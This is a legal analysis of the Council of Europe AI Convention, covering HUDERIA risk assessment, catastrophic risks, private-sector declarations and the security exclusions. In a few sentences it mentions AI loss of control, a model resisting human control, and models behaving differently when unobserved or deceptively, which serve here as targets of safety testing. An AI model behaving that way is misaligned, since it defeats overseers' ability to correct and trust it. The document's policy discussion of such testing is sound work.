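States' measures to promote reliability under Article 12 "could include" requirements for adequate quality and security throughout a system's lifecycle. The drafters have in mind technical standards, certification and other ways of checking robustness, accuracy, safety and cybersecurity. They want systems to be "secure and safe by design", meaning that developers treat security and safety as core requirements from the start. They also think such checks can help assess "more open-ended risks" for which rules alone give too little guidance, a description that fits the risks of frontier models well.

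For a frontier developer, the most useful part of Article 12 is probably security. Thieves who copy a model's weights (its learned numerical values) can run it without the developer's safeguards. A state could rely on Article 12 when requiring protection against such theft. Reliability itself is less helpful for addressing catastrophic risk. A model that gives accurate, dependable instructions for attacking a power grid is dangerous because it is reliable in the ordinary sense.

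### HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's assessment method

Since Article 16 does not explain how to assess a risk, the Council of Europe has published a method called HUDERIA. It grew out of the work of CAHAI, the committee that prepared the ground for the treaty. CAHAI's policy group asked the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI, to draft a proposal, which Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, set out with detailed questionnaires and a scoring system. The negotiating committee, CAI, adopted a much shorter and looser methodology on 28 November 2024. The Committee of Ministers approved it on 26 February 2025 and approved a set of supporting resources a year later, on 25 February 2026. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) combines the two. Its method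 has four elements:

1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The team describes the system, its purpose and the people it may affect, then looks for risk factors in its application, design and deployment. It maps possible harms and decides how much further assessment the system needs. It also asks whether anyone should build the system at all.
2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The team identifies who might be affected, considers its own blind spots and chooses how to consult people.
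3. **Risk and impact assessment.** The team examines how each harm could come about and judges its seriousness and likelihood in more detail.
4. **Mitigation plan.** The team decides what to do about each harm. Avoiding it is best, followed by reducing it, restoring people to their earlier position and, last, compensating them.

Teams may change the order or use only some of the elements, and they repeat the process as the system or its surroundings change.

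HUDERIA uses four variables to assess each harm: scale (how serious it would be), scope (how many people it would affect and for how long), reversibility (how far those people could return to their earlier situation) and probability. The first three together make up severity. The adopted text attaches no numbers to any of the variables and lets authorities or project teams decide whether to use scores, a matrix or plain judgement.

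The Council of Europe describes HUDERIA as non-binding guidance that is neither an aid to interpreting the Convention nor a means of implementing it, and says the 2026 resources are neither best practice nor minimum standards. A state would not breach the Convention by ignoring HUDERIA, and a developer's completion of every step would not prove that its home state had complied with Article 16. HUDERIA's influence will depend on whether regulators and companies find it useful.

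There is little public evidence on that so far. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA methodology for risk and impact assessment* records the launch of a training academy and an online platform on 16 June 2025. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Introduces HUDERIA for AI Risk and Impact Assessments*, pilots were meant to inform an updated version in early 2026. The 2026 publication contains no pilot results, and it lacks detailed material on stakeholder engagement and the division of responsibilities, which another Council of Europe committee was still due to provide during 2026.

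### A worked example

Because the adopted method has no numerical scales, an example with numbers has to use those of the 2021 proposal. Leslie and colleagues add three scores for each possible harm:

- **Gravity** runs from 1 for minor or moderate harm to 4 for catastrophic harm, a class that includes any loss of life.
- **People affected** runs from 0.5 for up to 10,000 people to 2 for more than a million.
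- **Likelihood** runs from 1 for "unlikely" to 4 for "very likely".

A total of 5 or less is a low risk, 5.5 to 6 moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 high, and 8 or more very high. The table applies these scales to a hypothetical general-purpose chatbot with several million users. The likelihoods are assumptions made for the example.

| Possible harm | Gravity | People affected | Likelihood | Total | Risk level |
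|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users mistake the chatbot for a person | 3 | 2 | 2 (possible) | 7 | High |
| Bad medical advice leads to a user's death | 4 | 2 | 2 (possible) | 8 | Very high |
| The chatbot helps an attacker start a pandemic | 4 | 2 | 1 (unlikely) | 7 | High |
| The same, if assessors think it possible | 4 | 2 | 2 (possible) | 8 | Very high |

An unlikely pandemic scores the same as users' confusion about whether they are talking to a machine, and lower than one death from bad advice. There are three reasons. The figure for people affected counts everyone the system might reach if it succeeds, rather than the victims of a particular harm, so it is always 2 for a popular chatbot. The top gravity score is the same for one death as for a million. And "unlikely" covers everything from a modest risk to a highly improbable one.

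Leslie and colleagues meant the total only as a first guide to how much scrutiny a project needs. When a harm scores high despite being unlikely, they recommend that experts and stakeholders confirm the low likelihood. A later stage reassesses severity and gives probability little or no weight. These checks would probably correct the result in the pandemic case, but a team that relied on the score alone could badly misjudge the risk.

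*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) criticises the index on other grounds. Severity can contribute 6 points and likelihood only 4, and the proposal does not justify that ratio. The gravity scale also pairs each level of seriousness with a particular duration, so a grave but brief harm has no obvious place on it.

The adopted version avoids these faults by dropping the numbers and treating scope and reversibility separately. A pandemic and a single death are both grave and irreversible, but they differ vastly in scope. The adopted version has no rule for acting on that difference, so two competent teams could assess the same model, agree on all the facts and still reach opposite conclusions about releasing it.

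### The dangers the treaty does not name

Frontier safety research concentrates on a few dangers. A model might help someone with little training to make a biological weapon, or help carry out cyberattacks on hospitals or power grids. People might also lose control of an AI system, which would then pursue aims its operators did not intend and could not correct. Neither the Convention nor the Explanatory Report mentions any of these dangers.

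The convention's negotiators knew about the catastrophic risks of AI. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report lists the Bletchley Declaration among the texts that inspired the talks. In that declaration, issued in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and problems of control.

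The treaty does not mention these dangers, which could mean that the drafters left them to other forums. Their examples of harm are mostly discrimination, surveillance and damage to democratic debate. The preamble includes human health among the "wider risks", but the treaty is intended only to "encourage" consideration of these risks, not to require it. On the other hand, the drafters extended the treaty to the whole AI lifecycle so that it could cover future risks, and they accepted that AI would bring challenges no one could yet foresee. Such general wording does not exclude a danger just because the text does not mention it.

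HUDERIA does not settle the matter either. Its 17 areas of concern include physical integrity, with a reference to the right to life, but the examples are faulty design, dehumanising treatment and manipulation. Its risk factors include malicious misuse, high levels of automation, "dual-use" and "capability escalation". A team already worried about biological weapons could record its concern under one of these headings, but nothing in the list would prompt anyone to consider them for the first time.

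### The argument from the right to life

The best argument for including catastrophic risk starts from Article 4 of the AI Convention, which requires Parties to keep AI activities consistent with their human rights obligations, including the duty to protect life. Under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state must refrain from unlawful killing and take reasonable steps to protect people from threats to their lives, including threats from companies. Lawyers call this second duty a positive obligation. On this argument, an AI model that could cause many deaths poses a risk to human rights, and Article 16 requires the state to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate that risk.

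The European Court of Human Rights has developed the obligation furthest in cases on dangerous activities. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the slum beside it. An expert report had warned of the danger two years earlier. The Court found a violation of Article 2 and held that the duty to protect life applies to any activity, public or not, that may endanger it. States must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, and the public must have access to essential information about the risk. These requirements are much more specific than anything in Article 16 of the AI Convention.

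*Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) concerned decades of illegal dumping and burning of waste near Naples, much of it by criminal groups. The Court held that scientific uncertainty about the exact effects on each resident's health did not excuse Italy from its duty, because investigating and assessing the risk was part of that duty. This reasoning helps the argument about AI because governments often defend inaction by saying that the evidence is incomplete.

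In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women complained that their government was doing too little about climate change. The Court found a violation of Article 8, on private and family life, partly because Switzerland had not quantified its limits on greenhouse gas emissions. It did not rule on Article 2, though it regarded the duties under the two articles as largely similar. Positive obligations can therefore extend to a diffuse, long-term danger with many contributors. The Court also rejected the defence that one country's efforts would make no difference. A government might otherwise raise that defence about AI models built by several companies around the world.

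The analogy is limited because the Court relied on a strong scientific consensus about climate change and on targets that states had already accepted. There is no comparable agreement about loss of control, and the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 described wide disagreement among experts about how likely it is. The Court also stressed that climate change called for its own approach, so lawyers cannot simply apply the result to AI. It rejected the complaints of the four individual women because they had not shown that climate change affected them intensely enough. Someone who merely feared an AI-assisted pandemic would probably face the same obstacle, so a court might examine a state's precautions only after people had died.

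Even where Article 2 applies, it does not require governments to eliminate every risk. They have wide discretion over how to comply, and the Court does not impose "an impossible or disproportionate burden". Outside Europe, the argument rests mainly on Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have ratified. The UN Human Rights Committee reads Article 6 as covering reasonably foreseeable threats to life from private companies, but its interpretations are not binding.

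On balance, the argument succeeds for biological attacks and for cyberattacks that endanger life. It would be strange for a treaty on AI and human rights to cover a biased hiring program but not a system that could help kill thousands of people. Loss of control is a harder case because its probability is so disputed, but a state that accepted the danger as real could not treat it as outside the treaty's subject. Whether a state must also protect people in other countries depends on the rules about cross-border harm.

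### A test built around intended use

The main objection is to Article 16's method, which requires measures to take account of "the context and intended use" of a system. As with Article 8, a test tied to context suits a single-purpose system better than a general-purpose model. A general-purpose model is meant to help with almost anything, but no developer intends it to help with a biological attack, so an assessment that considered only intended use could miss the worst dangers.

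Article 16 does not require governments to assess only a model's ordinary uses. Context and intended use are among several factors to consider, and Article 16(1) covers all "potential impacts". Misuse that a developer can foresee is part of the context in which it releases a model, so the article does not necessarily exclude catastrophic misuse. However, a government could follow the wording conscientiously and assess a long list of ordinary uses without ever considering what malicious users could do with the model.

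The objection is stronger when applied to loss of control. Here the danger may come from the model's own behaviour, whatever its users intend, and may arise before the model has any users. Assessing it requires tests of the model itself, such as whether it behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved. The closest the Convention comes to addressing this is a suggestion in the drafters' commentary on Article 15 that some systems should have constraints they cannot override.

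### How developers' own frameworks differ

Frontier developers base their safety frameworks on what a model can do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework covers similar areas and adds harmful manipulation and the risk that a model might resist human control. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and on AI that could automate AI research. Under these types of frameworks, testers look for dangerous abilities, and the developer strengthens its safeguards if they find one. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

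A HUDERIA assessment would be better than a developer's framework at finding a system that wrongly denies people welfare benefits, but worse at finding one that could help make a pathogen. Developers' frameworks contain little about discrimination, privacy or fair trials, so a state could not rely on them alone to satisfy Article 16. They are also company policies, which a developer can rewrite when it chooses.

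They may nevertheless strengthen the case for state action. The duty to protect life depends on what the authorities knew or ought to have known, which is why the expert report mattered in *Öneryıldız*. When a developer publishes test results showing that its model could give real help to an attacker, its home government can no longer plausibly claim that it did not know of the danger.

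## How each state decides what applies to private companies

The duties in Articles 8, 9 and 14 to 16 apply automatically to a state's public bodies. Article 3(1) determines whether they also apply to private companies. Under subparagraph (a), each Party must apply the Convention to public authorities and to private actors "acting on their behalf". Under subparagraph (b), it must "address risks and impacts" from the AI activities of all other private actors in a way that conforms with the Convention's object and purpose. Most of what a frontier developer does, such as training models and selling subscriptions, falls under (b).

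A state can meet the duty in (b) either by applying the substantive provisions (Chapters II to VI) to private companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must file a private-actor declaration stating its choice with the Secretary General of the Council of Europe when it signs or ratifies.

The choice does not affect the rest of the treaty. For example, Article 24 requires every Party to report what it has done under both (a) and (b), so a state that takes other measures must still describe them to the other Parties.

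### A binding duty with a choice of means

Commentators often call this arrangement an opt-in. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study of the negotiations that draws on interviews, Hoxtell (2025) concludes that "the opt-in approach prevailed" and describes private-sector uses of AI as excluded from the treaty.

The term "opt-in" fits Chapters II to VI, which cover companies only if a state so decides, but not the treaty as a whole. A state that did nothing about its AI companies would breach Article 3(1)(b), whereas under a true opt-in it would owe nothing. A state also cannot avoid this duty through a reservation, the usual way to exclude part of a treaty. The Convention allows only one reservation, for federal states, according to Ævarsdóttir (2024) in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*, a report for the Parliamentary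 Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE).

Article 3 also has no default for states that file no declaration, whereas an opt-in or an opt-out would have one. A state that ratified without filing a declaration would breach its duty to file one and would still have to address the risks from private companies.

The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report supports this reading. According to paragraph 29, every Party must adopt or maintain measures against the risks, not just acknowledge them, and only the nature of the measures can vary. However, the same paragraph allows "administrative and voluntary measures" and does not require new legislation. A government could therefore argue that its developers' published safety commitments, perhaps with some official guidance, are enough.

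The Convention sets no clear minimum for such measures. They must be "appropriate" and conform with the treaty's very general purpose. A voluntary code that the main developers had signed and were following might meet this standard. A code that no developer had signed would leave the risks unchanged, so a state could hardly claim to have addressed them. Most real cases would fall between these two, and the text provides little guidance on them.

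The one firm limit in Article 3 is that a state carrying out its duty under (b) may not derogate from its international obligations on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, or limit how they apply. A European state that chooses other measures therefore keeps all its positive obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights.

The two options are also similar, because Chapters II to VI accept existing laws, guidance and industry agreements as measures. They differ mainly in which subjects a state must cover. A state that applies the chapters needs a measure for each subject on which they impose a duty, such as identifying AI-generated content, handling complaints and assessing risks. A state that takes other measures must address the risks from companies overall, but can decide that one of these subjects needs no measure.

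### How the wording changed

The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* of 6 January 2023 covered AI systems throughout their lifecycle, whether public or private actors were responsible for the activities. It defined an "artificial intelligence provider" as any person or body that develops a system to put it into service, which would include every frontier developer.

Stoyanova describes this as direct regulation of private actors. That may be too strong, because most of the draft's articles required "each Party" to ensure something, so the rules would still have applied to companies through national law. The draft also treated the public and private sectors differently. One chapter covered only public authorities, while another covered essential goods and services, such as health, housing, finance, employment and digital information, whether a public body or a company provided them.

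The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention* (July 2023) removed the definition of a provider and the reference to public and private actors. The draft covered any AI system with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The committee's chair had proposed this wording, and the committee had not yet discussed it. Stoyanova considers the deletion a reduction in protection. But a scope clause that mentions neither sector can cover both, and Ævarsdóttir later supported very similar wording because it did not exclude companies.

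By the draft of 18 December 2023, the negotiators had three options. Ævarsdóttir reports that further proposals, with opt-out clauses, followed before the last plenary session in March 2024.

| Text | Public authorities and those acting for them | Other private companies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Convention applies | Convention applies |
| July 2023 | Convention applies | Same wording, with no separate mention |
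| December 2023, option A | Convention applies | Same wording, with no separate mention |
| December 2023, option B | Convention applies | State takes "appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention" |
| December 2023, option C | State takes all appropriate measures, including legislation | State takes steps to "address progressively risks and impacts", in accordance with the Convention's requirements |
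| Opt-out proposals, before the final plenary | Convention applies | Convention applies unless the state opts out |
| Final text | Convention applies | State addresses risks and impacts, by applying Chapters II to VI or by other appropriate measures |

The final text is closest to option C, with two changes. It omits the word "progressively", so a state owes the whole duty from the day the Convention binds it. But it loosens the duty by requiring only conformity with the Convention's object and purpose, whereas option C required steps that accorded with the Convention's requirements. The second change matters more, because it allows a state to set aside five chapters of requirements and still comply.

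According to Ævarsdóttir, the drafting group introduced this compromise at the very end of the talks, and the plenary did not meaningfully discuss it. The Committee of Ministers sent the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024) to the Assembly on 20 March. The wording of Article 3(1) in that draft was already almost identical to the version the ministers adopted in May.

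### Who wanted companies left out

The negotiations were confidential, so the evidence on the parties' positions comes from press reports and Hoxtell's interviews. There are few official documents to check these against, although Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* includes some member states' comments on the first draft. The accounts agree that the United States led the effort to exclude private companies. Euractiv described such a US-led push as early as June 2023, in *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty*.

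According to Hoxtell, American officials made clear from the start that they could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and the Biden administration could act only within existing law. Its executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. The officials also accepted rules for companies working on behalf of those agencies, because American policy already covered such companies.

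Hoxtell names Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom as supporters of the American position. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, a law firm's note from the final months of the talks, adds Israel and reports that these four countries and the United States threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. Of the five, only the United Kingdom was a member of the Council of Europe.

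The European Commission led the resistance. It wanted the treaty to match the AI Act, which covers both public and private bodies, and to make clear that companies have responsibilities too. The opt-out was already a concession by the Commission. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* describes it as an attempt to meet American concerns, and the plenary could not agree on it. According to Hoxtell, the Commission secured the requirement that each state declare how it will deal with companies. The United States could sign without openly exempting its companies from a human rights treaty.

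EU members were less determined than the Commission. Hoxtell lists Germany, France, Spain and five others among the states that considered wide participation more important than an ambitious text. They risked little, since the AI Act would apply in their countries whatever the treaty required.

Three American trade groups openly lobbied against binding requirements for the private sector in a letter to Secretary of State Antony Blinken, according to SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts*. They feared that the United States would surrender regulatory authority to an unelected European body. Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part in the talks, but Hoxtell found that private-sector representatives limited their input because they expected no new direct obligations. Their attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft.

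### Objections and replies

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected to the scope on 11 March 2024, just before the compromise. The Committee of Ministers had asked for a "transversal" (cross-sector) instrument, and the EDPS argued that limiting the treaty to public authorities would contradict that aim. CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty* reports that the EDPS called the text a missed opportunity. The final version partly answers this objection by imposing a duty concerning private companies.

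Civil society groups made similar demands in several open letters. ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs* called for the convention to cover the public and private sectors equally, and CADE reported that Canadian organisations and experts had appealed separately to their own government. Ævarsdóttir quotes one letter warning that leaving out the private sector would give companies "a blank check". Another letter, to Blinken, argued that the United States could seek an exception for itself without asking every other country to give up safeguards.

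After the text was final, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, an observer at the talks, objected that treating companies separately left an important gap in protection, partly because it allowed non-binding regulation. PACE welcomed the draft but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally.

Ævarsdóttir, the Icelandic parliamentarian who prepared the Assembly's opinion, called the result a system "à la carte". She preferred option A but would have accepted an opt-out with strict conditions, because the treaty would then have covered companies by default. She thought it unrealistic to reopen the negotiations, so she proposed no amendment on the point. Instead, her draft opinion urged all Council of Europe member states to apply Chapters II to VI to companies. She regarded the reporting duty in Article 24 as compensation for the weaker scope.

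Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiating committee, defended the approach in an interview with ANSA (2024) during the talks. He said the dispute was about how far a treaty could oblige states to take specific measures on the private sector and how much it should leave to their discretion. Countries have different traditions of regulating business, he said, and the treaty, unlike the AI Act, was addressed only to states.

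Schneider's last point does not answer the critics, because they could accept a treaty addressed to states and still want it to require the same protection from companies as from public bodies. The argument about participation is better. Hoxtell reports that negotiators saw a flexible clause as a way to attract states that were unwilling or politically unable to regulate their companies. All five countries that reportedly threatened to stay out have signed, but none had ratified by October 2026.

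Article 3 expressly preserves states' positive obligations to protect people from companies. This weakens the draft opinion's argument that the clause goes against those obligations, and it makes the critics' phrase "a blank check" an exaggeration. Their complaint about legal certainty is stronger, because the treaty alone does not show what a given Party will require of a chatbot company, and a declaration may add very little.

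### The declarations on record

Only three of the 21 signatories had filed a private-actor declaration by 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

| | Date | Option chosen | Means named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024, at signature | Chapters II to VI | None |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025, at signature | Other appropriate measures | None |
| European Union | 15 May 2026, at ratification | Chapters II to VI | The AI Act, with other EU law as a possible supplement |

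Norway's declaration is a single sentence committing it to apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to "activities of private actors". It contains no exceptions, does not single out any type of company or stage of development, and does not identify the Norwegian laws that will implement this commitment.

Ukraine's declaration mostly repeats the Convention. In it, Ukraine promises other appropriate measures for private entities outside subparagraph (a), consistent with the Convention's object and purpose, but names none. This probably satisfies Article 3, which requires a state to specify which of the two options it will use. But it provides little of the "legal certainty and transparency" that the drafters gave as the reason for having declarations. The other Parties may not learn what Ukraine actually does until its first report.

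The EU's declaration is the most detailed and the most heavily qualified. It covers private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, and it applies the chapters to them "through the implementation of" the AI Act. The list omits development, but a developer that sells or uses its model in the EU is still covered. If a company only trained a model there, the EU would still have the general duty to address risks.

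It is less clear what happens if the AI Act falls short of something in Chapters II to VI. The better reading of the declaration is that the EU must still meet the chapters in full and would have to fill any gap with other law, because Article 3 offers no third option of applying only the parts that a Party's legislation already covers. The declaration could also be read, less convincingly, as a promise only to apply the Act.

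The United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the United States filed no declaration when they signed. Article 3 allows a state to file at ratification instead, so not filing at signature was not a choice of either option. Their reported position in the talks makes "other appropriate measures" the more likely choice.

A Party may amend its declaration "at any time" by submitting a new one, and Article 3 requires neither a notice period nor the consent of the other Parties. The drafters expected states that start with other measures to develop their approach as their regulation of the private sector evolves. But a state that applies Chapters II to VI can also switch to other measures. For example, a new Norwegian government that found those chapters too demanding could adopt Ukraine's wording.

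### One chatbot company, two declarations

Suppose the Convention is in force, Norway and Ukraine have both ratified it, and neither has changed its declaration. A company has a subsidiary in each country and offers the same general-purpose chatbot to the public in both. A private school asks the chatbot about a teacher who has applied for a job. The chatbot falsely replies that she has a conviction for theft, and the school rejects her.

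| | Norway | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Someone answers for the harm | Article 9 requires it | The state may choose this as a measure |
| The teacher can complain to an authority | Article 14 requires it | The state may choose this as a measure |
| She can obtain information to contest the decision | Article 14 requires it, if the state judges that the system could significantly affect human rights | The state may choose this as a measure |
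| Measures exist to identify and reduce such errors in advance | Article 16 requires them | The state must address the risk, by means of its choice |
| Existing human rights obligations apply | Yes | Yes |
| The state reports on its measures for companies | Yes | Yes |

Norway would need an answer in each row of the table. Ukraine could rely on a code in which developers promise to correct false statements about real people, if the code worked well enough to count as addressing the risk. The teacher might then have no complaint procedure that stems from the Convention, but she would still have any protection that national defamation and data protection law offers. Both countries must also protect her private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

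The company might therefore notice no difference at first. If Ukrainian law already gave the teacher a regulator to complain to, the chatbot would operate under much the same rules in both countries. The declarations would matter more if a government later wanted to deregulate. Ukraine could abolish the complaint procedure as long as it addressed the risk another way. Norway would first have to replace the procedure or amend its declaration. An amendment is legally easy, but every other Party would see it.

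### When a government contract changes the track

The difference between the two countries disappears if the customer is a government ministry. Subparagraph (a) applies the whole Convention to private actors working on a public authority's behalf, whatever the state has declared about other companies, and the state cannot change this by amending its declaration. In countries that choose other measures, public contracts may be the only way Chapters II to VI apply to a frontier developer's work.

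The drafters define a public authority as any public-law body, from a supranational organisation to a municipality, or any private person exercising "prerogatives of official authority". A company that a state had empowered to issue fines would therefore be a public authority when it issued them. Few frontier developers are in that position, so the more important question is when a supplier acts on an authority's behalf.

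The Explanatory Report mentions activities that an authority delegates to a company or directs it to carry out. Its examples include companies "operating pursuant to a contract with a public authority", other private provision of public services, and "public procurement and contracting". Read literally, this wording could cover anyone who sells anything to the state.

Stoyanova supports a narrower test, linking subparagraph (a) to the general rules on when international law treats a company's conduct as the state's own. Under those rules, the company must either be empowered by law to exercise governmental authority or act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. She accepts that the treaty, the commentary and the general rules use different terms, and that the meaning of "acting on behalf" could be contentious.

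The treaty's wording suggests a position between the two. A firm that runs a police call centre acts on behalf of the police, but a firm that sells them cars does not act on their behalf when it builds the cars. The reference to procurement still makes sense on this view, because buying an AI system is the public authority's own activity and must comply with the Convention.

Each activity therefore needs its own answer. Suppose a labour ministry hires a developer to provide a chatbot that advises officials on claims for unemployment benefit:

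- **Training the underlying model.** If the developer trained it earlier for all its customers, it did not act for the ministry, and the work stays under (b). If the ministry commissioned a new model, the training would probably fall under (a).
- **Adapting the model to benefit rules.** The developer does this on the ministry's instructions, so it falls under (a). The drafters list fine-tuning for a specific task as an activity within the lifecycle.
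- **Running and monitoring the ministry's version.** This also falls under (a), because the developer is operating part of a public service.
- **Deciding claims with the chatbot's help.** This is the ministry's own activity and falls under (a).
- **Selling the same underlying model to a bank.** This stays under (b).
- **Using the ministry's data to train the next general model.** The developer would be doing this for its own purposes, which points to (b). The ministry's decision to hand over the data falls under (a).

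Ordinary subscriptions are harder to classify. If officials use the standard chatbot on the same terms as everyone else, their use falls under (a). The developer, however, is providing its usual service and takes no particular instructions from the ministry, so it is doubtful that the developer acts on the ministry's behalf, although the commentary's broad reference to contracts supports the opposite view. The case for applying (a) to the developer is weaker still when the ministry buys through a cloud company and has no contract with the developer.

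Even where the developer's own work stays under (b), a contract can affect the developer indirectly. A system that helps decide benefit claims could significantly affect people's rights, so the documentation duty in Article 14 would apply alongside the risk assessment duty in Article 16. The state can hardly meet these duties unless the ministry knows how the developer tested the underlying model and what limitations it found. The obvious way to get this information is to make disclosure a condition of the contract.

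How much a government can demand in a contract depends on its bargaining power. A large government, or several buying together, could demand test results and access for auditors. A small one might have to choose between the developer's standard terms and no contract. If it accepted terms that left it unable to assess the system, the state, not the developer, would be at fault under the Convention. These rules largely don't apply to contracts with defence ministries, because Article 3(4) excludes matters of national defence from the Convention.

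## Exclusions for national security, defence and research

Article 3 has three exclusions, for national security, national defence and early research. Together they cover much of what happens to a frontier model before the public can use it, and some of what happens afterwards.

| | National security | National defence | Research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Provision** | Article 3(2) | Article 3(4) | Article 3(3) |
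| **Subject** | Activities "related to the protection of" a state's national security interests | "Matters relating to national defence" | Research and development on systems "not yet made available for use" |
| **Effect** | The state "shall not be required" to apply the Convention, but may | The Convention does not apply | The Convention does not apply |
| **Limits in the text** | An "understanding" that the activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the state's democratic institutions | None | The Convention does apply if testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

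The research exclusion also leaves intact the Convention's provisions on supervised test environments and on sharing information about research risks.

### How far the security and defence exclusions stretch

Under Article 3(2), a state that ratifies the Convention can either require its intelligence service to assess AI systems in line with Article 16 or leave the service out. According to paragraph 32 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, the exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entities" that carry out the work. A developer that adapts a model for an intelligence agency therefore gets the same treatment as the agency, although a contractor acting for a public authority would normally fall under the whole Convention.

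The Convention does not define national security, and a state that relies on the exclusion does not have to announce it. The words "related to" require only a loose connection. Ævarsdóttir's report for the Parliamentary Assembly proposed that states should be able to restrict the Convention only where an activity is "necessary to protect" national security or defence, and one option in the December 2023 draft referred to "essential" national security interests. The final text adopted neither wording. The word "its" still limits the exclusion to a state's own interests. A developer's sale to a foreign intelligence agency therefore qualifies only if the developer's own government can connect the sale to its own security, which close allies could often do.

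The defence exclusion in Article 3(4) comes from the Council of Europe's Statute, which keeps national defence outside the organisation's remit. States cannot opt to bring defence matters within the Convention. A government that chooses to assess its military AI systems does so under its own law, and the Convention does not entitle other Parties to be told about it. Paragraph 36 of the Explanatory Report adds that other international law still covers military AI.

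The boundary between national security and defence is often unclear. Suppose an army unit and a civilian agency both use a model to find intruders in the computers that run a power grid. The army's work may be outside the Convention altogether, while the agency's is outside only if the state chooses to exclude it. A government that wants neither covered does not need to decide where the boundary lies.

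The national defence exclusion is harder to apply to routine administration. Read literally, "matters relating to national defence" would include a defence ministry's use of a chatbot to answer soldiers' questions about their pensions. On a narrower reading, this is personnel administration, which every ministry does, and the Convention would apply. The narrower reading seems more sensible, but neither the article nor the commentary settles the question.

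### Dual-use systems and ordinary policing

Nearly every frontier model is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and security uses. Under paragraph 32, the security exclusion applies "only if and insofar" as the activities relate to protecting national security, and dual-use systems remain within the Convention insofar as they have other intended purposes. A state therefore has to assess each use of a model separately. If an intelligence agency translates intercepted messages with the same model that the tax office uses for taxpayers' letters, the state may exempt the agency's use but not the tax office's.

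The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025), which proposed that the EU conclude the treaty, describes the exclusions more narrowly, as covering activities "exclusively related" to national security, the military and research, in line with the AI Act's own exclusions. The word "exclusively" does not appear in Article 3. It would matter most where one airport system both checks passports and flags suspected spies. Under the Commission's wording, the Convention would cover the whole activity, whereas "insofar" suggests that it would cover the passport checks but not the flagging. The Commission's version would protect travellers better, but splitting the activity fits the text and commentary more closely.

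Sorting by use is harder when the same work serves all of a developer's customers. The developer trains the underlying model once, protects one set of weights and runs one set of tests for deceptive behaviour, and the results matter to both the army and the public. Because the model also has civilian purposes, this shared work should fall within the Convention once the research exclusion no longer covers it. A state could not reasonably excuse a developer from general safety testing merely because an intelligence agency was among its customers.

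The commentary on the defence exclusion does not discuss dual use, but the same reasoning should apply, since selling a model to banks does not become a matter of national defence just because an army also buys it.

The Convention still covers ordinary policing. Paragraph 32 includes the prevention, detection, investigation and prosecution of crimes, and even "threats to public security", as long as national security interests are not at stake. A police force that uses a model to search camera footage for a burglar must therefore comply with the Convention. If the same force is looking for a suspected terrorist, the government may decide that national security is at stake and exempt the search. The preamble's opposition to "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance" is a reason to read the national security qualification narrowly, but a preamble does not create a separate duty.

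### Is the security exclusion a blanket one?

Civil society groups that observed the talks urged governments in March 2024 to reject "blanket exemptions" for security and defence. Ævarsdóttir collected several objections, including their letter. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions warned that AI surveillance and data collection in the name of security could affect privacy and freedom of movement, assembly and expression. Amnesty International opposed the research exclusion too. The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights wanted any exemption to have a basis in law and to be necessary and proportionate.

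The Conference of INGOs, which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, argued that if the Convention creates no new rights and only adapts existing ones to AI, security services already have to respect everything in it and do not need an exemption.

The usual reply to criticism of the national security exclusion is that human rights treaties continue to apply. Article 3(2) refers to them, and paragraph 32 lists several, including the European Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Activities that interfere with a human right must have a basis in law and respect the essence of that right. Where the relevant treaty requires it, they must also be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. A government that used a frontier model to read everyone's email could not use Article 3(2) as a defence under those treaties.

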